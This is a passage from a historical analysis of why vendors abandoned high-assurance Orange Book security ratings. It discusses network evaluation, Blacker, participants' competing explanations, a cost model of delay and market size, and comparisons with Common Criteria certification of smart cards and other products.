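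Peter Neumann, who had worked on the Provably Secure Operating System at SRI, disagreed. He said that proving everything from the hardware up was untenable because the system would have changed by the time the proof was finished. He also considered code proofs "absolutely irrelevant if the specifications were wrong". He thought proof was mainly useful for finding design flaws, and that the search should start where the largest flaws were likely to be.

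Experience supported both sides. An early project at the System Development Corporation had the defect that Boyer and Moore described. Programmers changed the code without updating the detailed specification, and the mathematicians ended up writing the formal specification from the code. Such a specification may describe the program accurately, but it is not an independent statement of what the program should do. On Blacker, its later system for military networks, the company made the formal team check the design documents and the code, and trained the programmers in the formal notation. The team still had to write and prove its specifications about three times before they worked, and the proof did not cover Blacker's communications security.

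Smith's records from LOCK support both Neumann's view that design proof is worth the effort and Boyer and Moore's warning about the gap between a design and a program. The proofs uncovered many of the flaws in multilevel security, and comparing the specifications with the code uncovered others.

The disagreement is partly about what a rating guarantees. A proof used to find mistakes is worthwhile even if it covers only the design, but the gap between design and code matters a great deal when an agency relies on the rating as evidence that the running system cannot leak. A1's official name, Verified Design, was accurate, but a purchasing officer could easily have taken it to mean that the system itself had been verified.

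### What could have deterred buyers by 1990

Businesses had the clearest reason to stay away. According to MacKenzie and Pottinger, companies and civil agencies did not believe they faced the military's threats, and they had no elaborate system of clearances for the labels to represent. They wanted the features of the C classes and did not mind their modest assurance. Clark and Wilson's paper explained these preferences more than it caused them, so the preferences could have held down sales throughout the 1980s.

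Rothke (2001) made a similar argument in a trade press article, *The Orange Book Is Dead, Long Live the Common Criteria*, saying that government threats were "radically different" from those of corporate America. He was giving an opinion a decade later, without sales figures or a survey of users. He also wrongly criticised the model for lacking a well-defined initial secure state, since the definition that McLean analysed includes one.

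A wrong threat model is a poorer explanation of weak sales to the armed forces. The Military Airlift Command had to keep Secret records away from uncleared users, and the military took the danger of hostile programs seriously. The exceptions were closed sites where everyone was already cleared for nearly all the data. For other defence users, the more plausible deterrent is that the products were awkward to use. That would explain why the NCSC's own managers, who understood the threat, refused to use the products on their list. However, Lipner cites informal reports that mandatory controls were useful at the Pentagon's data center. Neither piece of evidence measures how much awkwardness reduced sales, so the size of the effect is unknown.

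Gaps in the proofs probably turned away very few buyers directly. Before 1990, a purchasing officer would have had to follow specialist discussions to learn about System Z. Honeywell expected an A1 rating to bring few extra sales, which also suggests that few customers valued design proof enough to be troubled by what it left out.

The same gaps did make more work for vendors, who had to analyse each program that ran as a trusted subject and decide whether to close each covert channel. Closing a channel could slow the machine for every legitimate user, and customers trying out the product would have noticed the slowdown much sooner than the leak.

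## How personal computers and networks changed the problem

Print spoolers and covert channels caused trouble because many people shared one machine. During the 1980s more of those people got their own computers, and organisations began to connect those computers. A personal computer with one user needs less internal separation than a time-sharing machine. New desktop models also came out quickly, which shortened the useful life of a rating tied to particular hardware. Networks let data leave the system that evaluators had examined.

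If desktop computers removed the need for separation, high assurance declined because customers no longer needed it. If hardware aged too fast or networks outgrew the criteria, customers may still have needed it but been unable to buy it.

### One person, one machine

An officer with a computer to herself might still handle both a Secret order and an Unclassified schedule on it, and a program with a hidden function could copy the order into the schedule. She could now avoid this by using one machine for Secret work and another for everything else. Cheap desktop computers presumably made it less expensive to duplicate machines, though people still had to move data between them. Agencies could also run a whole network at "system high", with everyone on it cleared for its most sensitive data. According to the National Computer Security Center's *Trusted Network Interpretation* (1987), a guide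 to rating networks, this was common practice and required none of the guide's trusted features.

IBM evidently thought some personal computers needed more than this, since it designed Secure Xenix, its B2 system of the mid-1980s, for them. Several people could share a machine running Xenix, so the old problem of separating users remained. IBM handed the system to Trusted Information Systems, a small security company, and it had a rating under the name Trusted Xenix by December 1991, at least five years after IBM began. If vendors had failed mainly because they built for the wrong kind of computer, Secure Xenix should have been an attractive product. But IBM probably did not expect large sales, since it let a small company take the system over.

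While users were moving to separate machines, the NCSC had developers convert three sets of proof tools to run on Multics, a mainframe system: Gypsy from the University of Texas, the Hierarchical Development Methodology from SRI, and the Formal Development Methodology from the System Development Corporation. The Center presumably wanted its evaluators to be able to rerun vendors' proofs on its own computer. Multics hardware was less popular than the cheaper IBM and Digital mainframes, as Schaefer points out, so the conversions brought the tools few new users. Walker told MacKenzie and Pottinger that the Center's staff, "without actually advancing the technology at all", had "basically submerged it". The move to workstations made the conversions wasteful, but the Center had chosen to require them.

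Lipner, who saw the change from the vendor's side, said that besides running on ageing hardware, Digital's kernel was "an A1 timesharing system in a world that had largely moved to work stations". MacKenzie and Pottinger describe a vicious circle in which secure products took years to develop and evaluate, which left them expensive and out of date. Buyers chose newer, cheaper alternatives, and the low sales further raised the price of each secure copy.

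Faster product cycles made this worse even if evaluations took no longer than before. Suppose a vendor settles on a product's hardware five years before the product is rated. If competitors' machines double in speed every four years, they will be 2^(5/4), or about 2.4, times as fast as the rated product when it gets its rating. If they double every two years, they will be 2^(5/2), or about 5.7, times as fast.

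### Rating a network

The Orange Book's requirements assumed a system with a clear boundary around its trusted computing base. The *Trusted Network Interpretation* (TNI), which the Center's director signed on 31 July 1987, applied those requirements to networks. Its working group included Schell, by then at Gemini Computers, and Walker, by then at Trusted Information Systems. Both men had experience with the problem, and their firms stood to gain from criteria that covered network products.

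The TNI distinguished two kinds of network. Many were collections of computers that different officials had approved separately, each for its own range of classification levels. The National Computer Security Center conceded that rating such a network might be impractical, in which case the official who approved it would have to accept the risk without an evaluation. Only a network with a single design and a single approving authority could receive an Orange Book class as a whole. Evaluation of that kind of network went roughly as follows:

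1. The sponsor wrote a security policy for the entire network and a design that assigned parts of the policy to particular components.
2. Each component that enforced a part of the policy contained its own partition of the trusted computing base. One machine might only keep audit records, and a packet switch might not control individual users' access at all.
3. Evaluators checked each component against the requirements assigned to it. They could rate a component separately and reuse the result when another network included it.
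4. They then checked that the components together enforced the policy for the whole network.

A second part of the document covered services the Orange Book had barely addressed, such as protecting messages from alteration in transit and keeping the network available. Evaluators normally graded these as none, minimum, fair or good.

The last step in rating the network was necessary because the ratings of individual computers did not determine the rating of the whole. The Center gave the example of two computers that each label their data correctly but use incompatible codes. If the first computer's code for Secret means Confidential, the level below Secret, on the second, both can pass evaluation individually, but the second will treat every Secret file it receives from the first as Confidential. The TNI therefore required uniform labels from B1 upwards. A network can also provide multilevel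 protection even if its computers can't handle labels, provided that each computer runs at a single level and suitable interface units connect them.

*The Design and Evaluation of INFOSEC Systems* describes the essential question in the composition problem as which "global properties can be asserted" about a mixture of hardware and software products assembled to serve a community of users. The Trusted Network Interpretation (TNI) worked best where one organisation designed the whole network. Few real networks were designed that way, and the National Research Council's *Computers at Risk* (1991) concluded that the part of the TNI for rating whole networks had little direct use. The TNI's rules for connecting separately approved systems had not proved very useful either.

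### A leak through two computers

Incompatible labels are a mistake that a careful designer can correct. A harder difficulty arises when both computers work as their evaluators expected. Abrams, Child and colleagues (1990), in *Trusted Network Interpretation Environments Guideline*, a companion to the TNI, give an example with two machines. Computer A holds Top Secret and Secret data, and all its users have at least a Secret clearance. Computer B holds Secret and Confidential data, and all its users have at least a Confidential clearance. A link between them carries Secret data, which both may hold. Suppose that each has a B2 rating. An attacker could then try the following:

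1. A hidden program on A exploits a flaw to copy a Top Secret document into a Secret file.
2. A sends the file to B. The link allows this because the file now has a Secret label.
3. A hidden program on B exploits a flaw there to copy the file again, this time as Confidential, and a user with only a Confidential clearance reads it.

Officials had approved each computer on the assumption that a failure would expose data to people one level too low. When both fail, they expose it to people two levels too low, a range for which the guideline recommended B3. Abrams and colleagues call this the cascading problem.

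The difficulty of the attack depends on whether the two computers have the same weaknesses. If an attacker has a 10 per cent chance of defeating each computer, and the flaws are independent, the chance of defeating both is 0.1 × 0.1, or 1 per cent. A researcher named Lee had argued on similar grounds that two B2 systems in a row might resist attack about as well as one B3 system, or better, though he noted that independence is hard to demonstrate in practice. If both computers run the same operating system, an attack that works on one probably works on the other, and the chance of defeating both stays close to 10 per cent. The attacker also does not need physical access to both computers, since hostile software such as viruses could already travel between machines.

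The guideline included a quick test for cascading. Write R(A) for the set of levels that A may handle. For every pair of computers in the network, either the two sets must have no level in common or one must contain the other. Here

R(A) = {Secret, Top Secret} and R(B) = {Confidential, Secret}.

The two computers' ranges of classification levels both include Secret, and neither range contains the other, so the network fails the test. A network that passes has no cascading problem, but one that fails may still be safe, because the result doesn't depend on how the computers are connected. These two would fail even with no link between them. If the network does have a cascading problem, the owner can replace one of the computers with a B3 system, remove the link, control what software people install, or in some cases encrypt the data so that machines along the route cannot read it.

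Each remedy requires someone to know about every computer in the network, and no product evaluator had that information. In August 1990 the NCSC was still leaving it to future publications to explain, in general, how to build a trusted system from evaluated components.

### The objection to publishing

Schaefer writes that he and several others argued against publishing the TNI and a similar interpretation for databases. They thought researchers knew far less about building multilevel networks than about building a single trusted operating system. But many of the people who wrote the Orange Book had maintained that its principles would be adequate guidance for networks. The dispute went back to an Air Force summer study in the late 1970s, where specialists argued over whether anyone could verify the security of a system made from separate subsystems. Decades later, Schaefer still considered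 the question open. In 1989 he and two colleagues published a lightly disguised counterexample to a network architecture that complied with the TNI at A1.

The objectors could have pointed out that Schell had valued worked examples when he and his colleagues drafted the Orange Book's classes. The Center said that designers had already applied its approach to several complex systems, but Blacker, one of the networks it named as an illustration, was still four years from a rating. But waiting would have left vendors of network products guessing how evaluators would apply criteria written for a single computer. The Center tried to compromise by issuing the TNI for a trial period of at least a year and promising to revise it afterwards. The revision was still under way when the National Research Council's committee wrote its report.

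### Blacker

In 1984, the System Development Corporation began developing Blacker, a set of devices for securing the Defense Data Network, the military's long-distance computer network. They were meant to let trusted computers communicate across security levels over a shared network without having to trust its switches with readable data.

Blacker used end-to-end encryption, in which a device beside each computer encrypts data before it enters the network and a device at the other end decrypts it. A central service decides which computers may communicate and distributes the keys. This reduces the number of systems that officials have to consider. In an example from Abrams and colleagues, a message between two computers passes through seven systems, including local networks and gateways. With encryption at both ends, officials can treat everything in between as one system, so they have only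 three to consider.

Encrypted networks still need trusted software, however. The network has to read a message's address to deliver it, so the address must bypass the encryption unit. A faulty or hostile device could send the user's data through the same bypass, or mix up messages of different security levels before encrypting them. A mistake in distributing keys could expose data across the whole network.

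The developers used the Bell–LaPadula model for these access decisions, but it fit networks awkwardly. On a time-sharing computer, a program is a subject and a file is an object, but a computer on a network might look like a subject when it sends a message and an object when it receives one. The developers reported "many unusual situations" in which they had to go back to first principles.

Blacker's developers had also considered a single formal policy covering both access control and encryption. They gave up the idea because they knew of no formally specified encryption system that anyone had put into practice, and because they were developing a product, not doing research. They judged that such a policy would be beyond the state of the art and more than A1 required. Encryption therefore went through a separate assessment process, which was much older than the TNI and normally ended with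 a statement of the highest classification a device could protect. Blacker's A1 rating is evidence about its access controls, and a buyer had to rely on the separate assessment for the encryption.

The two specialities also treated secrecy differently. Computer security researchers relied on criticism from colleagues, so the company kept the formal specifications of the overall system unclassified, though for official use only. It classified the specifications of the individual devices at Secret or above, so fewer people could check them.

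Blacker received its A1 rating in 1991, after five years of evaluation and six years after SCOMP's final evaluation report. The rating is good evidence that a network product could meet the highest class, at least with the encryption handled separately. Because Blacker was built for a single government network, it is poor evidence of a market. It was apparently not on NSA's commercial list of December 1991, where Multics, SCOMP, Trusted Xenix and two local-network products account for all the high-class ratings.

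### Whether the need disappeared

Companies did sell high-assurance network products. The National Computer Security Center's *Final Evaluation Report, Verdix Corporation, Secure Local Area Network* (1990) records an evaluation under the TNI that was completed that July. The Verdix component is probably the B2 local-network product that NSA included in its count by October. Gemini Computers later earned an A1 rating for a network component that enforced mandatory access control, and the evaluation report's number dates it to 1994. So vendors could follow their customers to networks and still earn a high rating. But these firms were small or specialised, and the large computer companies mostly avoided the high classes on desktops and networks, as they had on mainframes.

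The need for separation also survived the move to personal computers. A server stores files or messages for many people, so it has to keep each person's data separate, much as a time-sharing machine did. The Military Airlift Command wanted security labels in its database server in 1990, and military customers bought the Standard Mail Guard, LOCK's successor, to control electronic mail between classified and unclassified networks. Vendors earned more B1 ratings in the 1990s than in the 1980s, which suggests that labels still had some value to buyers.

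The evidence that technology changed faster than evaluation is much clearer. When the National Research Council committee wrote its report, none of the computers that the NCSC had rated included network software in the evaluated product, although many customers would connect them to networks. For some of these computers, adding the software formally voided the rating and introduced security-critical code that nobody had evaluated. Buyers had to choose between the rated configuration and a computer that could communicate with others. The mismatch persisted in official guidance. *A Head Start on Assurance*, the proceedings of a NIST workshop, traced existing security policy guidance to computer and communications architectures of the early 1980s.

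These changes came too late to explain all of the decline. According to MacKenzie and Pottinger, the armed forces had more than two million computers and 10,000 local networks by the mid-1990s, but those totals do not show when users stopped depending on shared mainframes. Lipner's remark puts much of the move before 1990, early enough to have hurt Digital's kernel. In the early 1980s, however, time-sharing was still normal, and most large vendors were already not attempting B2 or above. Changing technology can explain why some projects became poor investments before they were finished and why a rating covered less of what customers used, but not why so few companies started such projects while their customers were still buying shared mainframes.

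## How participants and historians explain the decline

Most people who have explained the decline helped write the Orange Book or built products meant to earn its higher ratings. They knew things that never appeared in public documents. But each also had a career, company or set of ideas to defend, and many were recalling events from twenty or more years earlier.

Lipner and Schaefer each wrote a history. Yost (2012) interviewed Schell and Walker about their careers for an archive of computing history, in *An Interview with Roger R. Schell, Ph.D* and *An Interview with Stephen Walker*. Muehlhauser later asked Schell why security had improved so slowly, in *Roger Schell on long-term computer security research*. Neumann (2024) considered whether multilevel security deserved another attempt, in *Exploratory Investigation of Hardware-Software for Highly Assured Multilevel Security (MLS)*, and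 included statements from several veterans of the first attempt.

| Person | Part in the story | What he had at stake |
|---|---|---|
| Lipner | Studied multilevel security at MITRE, then led Digital's A1 project | The reputation of a cancelled product; he later ran Microsoft's own programme for writing secure software |
| Schaefer | Helped write the Orange Book; NCSC chief scientist from 1982 | The criteria, and KVM, on which he had done research |
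| Schell | Proposed the security kernel; first deputy director of the evaluation center | Gemini Computers and later Aesec, both sellers of high-assurance systems |
| Bell | Co-author of the Bell–LaPadula model; later an NCSC researcher | The model, and Trusted Xenix, on which he worked at Walker's company |
| Walker | Turned the government towards rating commercial products | Trusted Information Systems, which sold Trusted Xenix and helped other vendors to earn ratings |
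| Smith | Worked at Secure Computing, LOCK's developer | LOCK and its successors |
| Neumann | Helped design Multics and the Provably Secure Operating System | CHERI, a secure hardware design that his institute was developing |
| Bellovin | Security researcher, formerly at AT&T | Nothing, by his own account |
| Van Vleck | Helped to build the multilevel controls in Multics | The reputation of Multics, whose history website he runs |

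The table includes no purchasing officers, no evaluators, and no analysts who worked on a multilevel system every day. The evaluators' side comes mainly from what they wrote at the time. Van Vleck, who never used Multics with the multilevel controls switched on, recommends interviewing people who did, such as staff at Canada's Department of National Defence.

### A small market or a slow process

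Lipner concludes that the government bought too little to change how vendors built their products, and that neither businesses nor agencies valued what the higher classes required. He calls mandatory controls and the formal models behind them "blind alleys" that used up researchers' time and some of the vendors' time.

In his statement for Neumann, Lipner gives two reasons for the agencies' weak demand. Cheap personal computers and network connections removed much of the benefit of sharing one machine, and multilevel systems were painful to use. On the Navy's experimental message system, for example, an officer had to take extra steps to declassify a reply to a Secret message. Lipner thinks such difficulties were "probably" a major reason why too few customers wanted to buy. His explanation of the small market therefore includes two of the other explanations, the move to personal computers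 and the misfit between the model and its users.

Schaefer argues that an overcautious evaluation process drove vendors away, mostly because they could not predict how much a rating would cost or how long it would take. He traces much of this to mistakes by the people who wrote the Orange Book, who treated the glossary as an afterthought and did not ask experienced procurement officers to review the wording.

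Schaefer's verdict is more believable because it reflects badly on him, as a senior member of the organisation he blames. But it also lets him defend the ideas he cared about, because if the process failed, the criteria might have worked under better management. He still supports the seven fixed classes, and thinks it harmful to let buyers and vendors choose their own sets of requirements, because even sophisticated customers would struggle to compare the results. If Lipner is right about what customers valued, tying strong evidence to military labels was a serious drawback.

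Lipner and Schaefer disagree less about engineering. Lipner thinks the best part of Digital's kernel was its strict layering, in which each layer of software relies only on those beneath it. He says Microsoft later restructured Windows in the same way, though without multilevel security. Schaefer regrets that almost nothing on sale protects data as well as Multics or Gemini's A1 product did, but he doubts any vendor will now write a completely new operating system.

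Documents support parts of both accounts. The rating records confirm that few products reached the top classes, and the forum entries confirm that evaluators and vendors argued over requirements. Neither source records why a company stayed away. Schaefer remembers vendors giving up during evaluation but does not name them, and Lipner cites no survey for his claim that commercial customers would not use mandatory controls.

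LOCK's developers provide the best outside support for Schaefer's account, because they were reluctant to face a new team of evaluators due to the kind of uncertainty he describes. But the government had already paid for LOCK's development, so the case is weak evidence of how a company would decide whether to risk its own money.

Lipner did more than most to check his memory. He searched for documents to confirm his recollections, and in more than a few cases the documents refuted them. Sheila Brand, the Orange Book's main author, gave him her copies of the drafts, and a former evaluator found him a copy of the forum. But his history does not draw on internal government papers, and he believes that the code and detailed design documents for Digital's kernel are lost. Schaefer calls his own paper a personal reminiscence. His judgement that uncertainty drove vendors out relies on memory, but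 it deserves weight because he received their angry letters.

### Schell and Bell on vested interests

Schell mostly blames factors outside the evaluation process. Muehlhauser had asked him about slow progress on hard security problems, a wider question than why vendors abandoned B2 and above. Schell replied that nobody had committed enough money, and that influential groups had reasons not to. He said that security companies earned billions from the flaws in ordinary products, contractors charged repeatedly for solving similar problems, and intelligence agencies benefited from weaknesses in computers. NSA was responsible for both defending and exploiting computers. He added that the government lost its sense of urgency when the Cold War ended.

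Schell had met this kind of resistance long before the Orange Book. In the 1960s, as a young Air Force officer, he told the System Development Corporation to supply one version of its air-defence software to every radar site instead of a separate one for each. He told Yost that on-site support made up about 30 per cent of the contract, and that the company objected strongly. His superior backed him. The Air Force could insist because it was the customer for the whole system, but it had no such power over IBM or Digital, which sold mostly to other customers.

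Vested interests are a plausible cause, but Schell offers little evidence for them. His evidence about contractors is a couple of anecdotes from the aerospace industry. He also cites the Black Forest Group, a consortium of very large companies that gave up on a high-assurance system for managing encryption keys because it thought the opposition was too strong. Most of the security industry's growth came after vendors had stopped starting high-assurance projects, so the industry's interests better explain why nobody resumed them than why vendors stopped.

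Some of his examples fit Lipner's account better than his own, because they show large companies spending money on security early and finding few customers for it. Intel expected demand for security and built protection features modelled on those of Multics into its processors when chip space was scarce. Gemini's operating system was one of the few that used them, and Schell concedes that Intel did not get a good return. Honeywell did not get a good return on its long investment in Multics either.

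Schell and Lipner also differ over why Digital cancelled its kernel. Schell cites a 1991 paper by Paul Karger, who had worked on the kernel, for the claim that export controls were a major reason. Karger wrote only a year after the cancellation, so his account is less likely than Lipner's later ones to contain errors of memory. But the sentence Schell quotes is a forecast that controls "would likely have interfered" with many sales, and losing foreign sales could have made the market too small. Schell also presents the case as an example of government restricting access to research results, which the quoted sentence does not mention.

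Schell argues that government agencies discouraged commercial products by promising better ones of their own. He draws on a retrospective that Bell published on his own security model in 2005 and later added to. Bell reported that Dan Schnackenberg of Boeing, which had a high-assurance network product, blamed the NSA programme MISSI for putting "all the Class A1 vendors out of business". Schell says he saw similar behaviour himself, and that neither MISSI nor several later programmes delivered a system with an A1 rating.

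Schnackenberg and Schell both had competing products, but the argument is still worth taking seriously because an agency that expects a free or officially endorsed system next year has good reason not to buy a commercial one now. It applies mainly to the few companies that had already reached A1. It cannot explain why IBM, Hewlett-Packard and Sun stayed out, because they had mostly aimed lower.

### What customers bought instead

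Walker started the policy of rating commercial products and then ran a company that depended on it. According to *Orange Book Pallbearer* (2000), a biography from the security conference ACSAC, many people regarded him as the driving force behind the Orange Book. He had criticised some of the Center's decisions in his comments to MacKenzie and Pottinger, but he gave Yost no general explanation of the decline.

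His recollections are most useful on sales. Trusted Xenix never sold well, and the company owed its success to its firewall, a product that controls traffic between an organisation's network and the outside world. Trusted Information Systems prepared to sell shares to the public in 1996, and Walker put its final value at $360 million. Its staff included several of the best-known specialists in the field, yet it sold little multilevel security. The firewall's sales suggest that customers did care about security. The two products are only loosely comparable, though, because the firewall appeared when companies were connecting to the internet, and a customer could install one without replacing its operating systems.

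Dates in the interview need checking against other records. Walker thought Trusted Xenix earned its B2 rating in about 1985, but said he was unsure. Lipner's list has only one B2 rating for that year, which went to Multics.

In a statement for Neumann, Bellovin describes trying to build a multilevel system in about 1999 to control access to very sensitive data at AT&T. He gave up because the design needed trusted programs in many places to move data between levels. Too many people would have had to write them, and he had no assurance that they would be correct. AT&T did want secrecy, so his objection differs from the usual one that businesses care more about integrity. The print spooler presents a similar difficulty, but AT&T would have needed many such programs.

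Bellovin had doubted the Orange Book for longer than that. After the Internet Worm, a self-copying program, spread across the network in 1988, he reread the criteria and decided that they would not have stopped it. A senior colleague replied that B3 would have, because it required a thorough search for bugs, but Bellovin did not believe that a search could be that thorough. Some vendors were still working on high-assurance products when the worm struck, so this doubt came early enough to have contributed to the decline, but Bellovin does not say whether any customer shared it.

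Van Vleck remembers multilevel security on large shared computers as expensive, frustrating and ineffective. He says NSA's attempts to use it on the Center's own Multics machine led staff to change the rules locally, in ways that were probably not allowed. Schaefer similarly remembers that the Center's managers avoided the products on their own list.

Neumann blames industry and government buyers for ignoring good designs. He also faults the Orange Book for relying on software kernels while assuming that nobody could compromise the hardware. This technical criticism is reasonable, and it supports the case for the hardware his institute was developing. But a customer in 1988 probably wouldn't have rejected SCOMP over doubts about its processor.

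### The vicious circle

The historians MacKenzie and Pottinger connected several of these explanations in a vicious circle. In their account, a vendor loses some buyers because development and evaluation are slow, so it has to charge the others more, and the higher price drives more of them away.

An invented example shows how the causes combine. Suppose a product costs $40 million to develop and evaluate, and each sale brings in $50,000 after the expense of making and selling the copy. The vendor needs 40,000,000 / 50,000 = 800 sales to break even. Suppose also that each year of delay loses 25 per cent of the remaining buyers. If N buyers want the product at the start, the number left after t years is

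N × 0.75^t.

| Buyers at the start | Left after one year | Result | Left after five years | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 750 | $2.5 million loss | 237 | $28 million loss |
| 4,000 | 3,000 | $110 million profit | 949 | $7 million profit |

The loss on the product that started with 1,000 buyers and spent five years in development and evaluation required both a long delay and a small market. Someone in Schaefer's position could blame the delay, because without it the product would have had 200 more buyers than it needed. Someone in Lipner's position could blame the small market, because a product with 4,000 buyers survived the same delay. Both would be right, so it is a mistake to ask which of them has found the single cause.

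The table leaves out the rise in price. With 237 buyers, the vendor would have to earn about $169,000 on each sale to break even, more than three times the original margin. Some of the 237 would refuse to pay that, and the others would have to pay still more.

Uncertainty about the length of a delay can also keep a vendor out of a market where a prompt product would have been profitable. With 1,500 buyers at the start, a one-year delay gives a profit of about $16 million and a five-year delay a loss of about $22 million. A vendor that thinks the two equally likely expects to lose $3 million on average, so it may never begin, and historians who count abandoned evaluations would miss it.

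### Changes that would break the circle

In the example, which starts with 1,000 buyers, a five-year delay and a $40 million cost, each of these changes alone would let the vendor break even.

| Change | Sales needed | Buyers left |
|---|---|---|
| Shorten the delay to nine months | 800 | 806 |
| Start with 3,400 buyers | 800 | 807 |
| Lose 4 per cent of buyers a year instead of 25 | 800 | 815 |
| Cut the development cost to $10 million | 200 | 237 |

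Earlier rulings on the criteria, or ratings that carried over to new versions, would have shortened the delay. But nine months is less than the year NSA later expected for an ordinary C2 or B1 evaluation, and the delay in the example includes development. Enforcing purchasing rules or adding features that businesses wanted could have brought in more buyers, although Lipner doubts that the government alone was a large enough customer.

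The yearly loss of buyers depends largely on how fast competing products improve, so it probably rose as customers moved to desktop computers. Vendors could have reduced the loss by writing software that was easy to port to new hardware, unlike LOCK's.

Bell and Schell have both proposed reducing development costs by having researchers produce reference implementations, which are working secure versions of widely needed components that other developers could reuse. Several vendors could then share an expense that each had previously borne alone. Government funding would also relieve the vendor, as it did for LOCK, but it would shift the cost without reducing it.

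Smaller changes can succeed together even when each would fail alone. If the delay falls to one year and the development cost falls by $3 million to $37 million, the vendor needs 740 sales and has 750 buyers. With a five-year delay, the same saving would barely help, because the vendor would have only 237 buyers. A reform that failed in the 1980s may therefore have been a good one that needed to be combined with another.

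The historical numbers are much less certain than the invented ones. Nobody recorded how many buyers a vendor lost for each year of delay, and the rate was probably lower among agencies that could not legally put their data on an ordinary system. SCOMP sold fewer than 30 copies, which suggests that the starting market may have been small, although its unfamiliar interface may have put some buyers off. A market near that size would not have repaid $40 million even if the evaluation had taken no time.

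## What other assurance schemes show about the causes

The Orange Book's history alone cannot separate the causes of its decline, because the same vendors faced slow evaluators, few buyers and ageing hardware at once. Other schemes reduced one or two of these problems but kept the basic arrangement, in which a developer pays to produce evidence and an outside body judges it.

| Comparison | What differed from the Orange Book | What stayed similar |
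|---|---|---|
| Common Criteria | Licensed laboratories did the evaluating, and vendors could seek strong assurance without military features | Most vendors could choose whether to take part, and evaluators relied heavily on design documents |
| Smart cards | The product was small, and some buyers could not use an uncertified one | Vendors had to satisfy outside evaluators, again for each new version |
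| Avionics software | A regulator could refuse to approve the aircraft | Developers produced costly evidence for a government authority |
| A separation kernel | The software to be analysed was much smaller | NSA set demanding criteria, and no general rule made anyone buy the result |

No government set these schemes up as experiments, and each differed from the Orange Book in more ways than the table lists.

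### Licensed laboratories and separate levels

The NCSC evaluated only American vendors' products, so other countries set up their own schemes. MacKenzie and Pottinger report that critics abroad, especially in Britain, disliked how the Orange Book tied features to assurance. They also suspected that design proof had been difficult partly because the systems were large. The formal specification of Digital's VAX kernel alone would have run to more than 12,000 lines.

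The international Common Criteria, which replaced both the Orange Book and the European criteria at the end of the 1990s, mostly followed the European approach. An evaluation works roughly as follows:

1. The vendor states which security functions the product has and which Evaluation Assurance Level (EAL) it is aiming for, from EAL1 up to EAL7. It may adopt a protection profile, a standard set of requirements for one type of product.
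2. A licensed laboratory examines the documents and tests the product.
3. A national certification body reviews the laboratory's work and issues the certificate.

A common rough conversion matches EAL5 with B2, EAL6 with B3 and EAL7 with A1. It compares only the evidence, so a product at EAL6 may do far less than a B3 operating system. One of the Orange Book's early backers told MacKenzie and Pottinger that this freedom to pick and choose had gone too far and that people would "get hurt real bad".

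Common Criteria's official *Certified Products List* had 1,786 valid certificates in July 2025. Of these, 529 were at EAL5 or above and 176 at EAL6 or above, whereas vendors earned 15 Orange Book ratings at B2 or above in fifteen years. France, Germany and the Netherlands issued 508 of the 529. Operating systems, for which the Orange Book was mainly written, had only 39 valid certificates at any level, so they accounted for at most about 7 per cent of those at EAL5 or above.

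Many vendors are therefore willing to seek high assurance, but mostly not for operating systems. This helps show whether Orange Book customers had objected to the price of assurance or to the military features that came with it, such as security labels. Few operating systems reached the top levels even after vendors could offer the assurance without those features, so dropping them was apparently not enough to create a market. In 2020 one vendor, Green Hills Software, claimed to have the only operating system certified at EAL6 or higher.

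The laboratories relieved the shortage of evaluators. atsec's *One Year of EUCC* counts more than 238 evaluations by atsec alone under the German, Swedish and Italian schemes, over three times as many as the NCSC completed under the Orange Book. If the shortage had been the main obstacle, highly rated operating systems should have become much more common. But the change of evaluator removed only part of the delay. Lipner says that early Common Criteria evaluations still required extensive design documents and frequent interpretations. The official statistics omit prices and durations, so they don't measure how much time vendors saved. A vendor also chooses and pays its laboratory, which gives the laboratory a reason to be lenient, so some of the growth in certificates may reflect easier scrutiny.

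Vendors had little reason to seek high levels. Jackson (2007) pointed out in *The Common Criteria* that a company whose competitors have no certificates may gain nothing from getting one, and has even less reason to pay for a high level. The limits of international recognition, the main confounding factor in this comparison, also discouraged high levels. BAE Systems (2012) announced that STOP OS, the descendant of SCOMP, had reached EAL4+, which it called the highest rating recognised by international mutual agreements. (A plus sign means that the product meets some requirements beyond its level.) An operating system vendor that paid for EAL6 might get no credit abroad for the difference, much as a B3 rating had brought an export review instead of extra foreign sales. European governments did recognise higher levels for smart cards, under a separate agreement called SOG-IS.

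### Smart cards

A smart card contains a chip that stores keys or identity data and performs a few operations with them. In July 2025, chips, smart cards and related devices accounted for 712 of the valid certificates, or 40 per cent. They account for 32.8 per cent of all certificates ever issued, compared with 3.9 per cent for operating systems, according to sec-certs' *Common Criteria*, a set of charts from a project that analyses certificates.

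The official statistics do not break down levels by product type, but French certificates suggest that cards account for many of the certificates at high levels. Of France's 421 valid certificates, 294 were at EAL5 or above. Records that sec-certs collected for May and June 2026 include French certificates at EAL4+ and EAL5+ for software on identity cards. Counting certificates overstates the number of products, because one version of this software has separate certificates for different configurations, such as those for producing electronic signatures and controlling access to identity data.

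Some card makers cannot sell without a certificate. Tachograph cards, for example, identify lorry drivers to the device that records their driving time, and under European Union rules national authorities may not approve one until it has a security certificate. In February 2025 the EU opened EUCC, a common certification scheme based on the Common Criteria, to replace SOG-IS. Thales's *Introducing EUCC* reports that the French cybersecurity agency issued the first two certificates about six weeks later, one of them for the company's tachograph card.

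Cards also sell in large numbers, so each one carries only a small share of the development cost. LOCK cost $23 million to develop, or about $767,000 for each of its 30 customers. If a card maker spent the same amount and sold 10 million cards, development would add $2.30 to each card's cost, including 35 cents for the formal assurance. A real card should cost much less than LOCK to develop, because it does so little.

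Frequent new versions have not ended certification either. The French identity-card certificates last five years, while an American certificate for Juniper's network software, issued in the same period, lasts two. A card maker that changes its chip or software may need another evaluation, but millions of expected sales can cover the expense. The EU has also tried to avoid repeating work on similar products. Its 2025 amendment to the EUCC rules lets certification bodies decide case by case whether they can certify a whole product series. Orange Book vendors at B2 and above had less scope to spread the expense of evaluation, because their markets were small and the ratings maintenance scheme was not meant for them.

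Smart cards therefore support the explanation that high cost and few buyers caused the decline, and they show that vendors will accept repeated evaluation when sales justify it. The cards' small size lowers the cost of evaluation, high sales volume spreads that cost, and legal requirements guarantee some of the buyers. Card issuers may also worry more about attacks than the typical operating system buyer does, since they have to assume that a thief will have the card in hand. The smart card evidence doesn't show which of these advantages matters most.

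### Avionics software

Aircraft manufacturers have even less choice than card makers. A regulator has to approve an aircraft's design, including the software that safe flight depends on, before an airline can put it into service. An airline cannot waive that approval the way the Air Force dropped its requirement for C2 personal computers.

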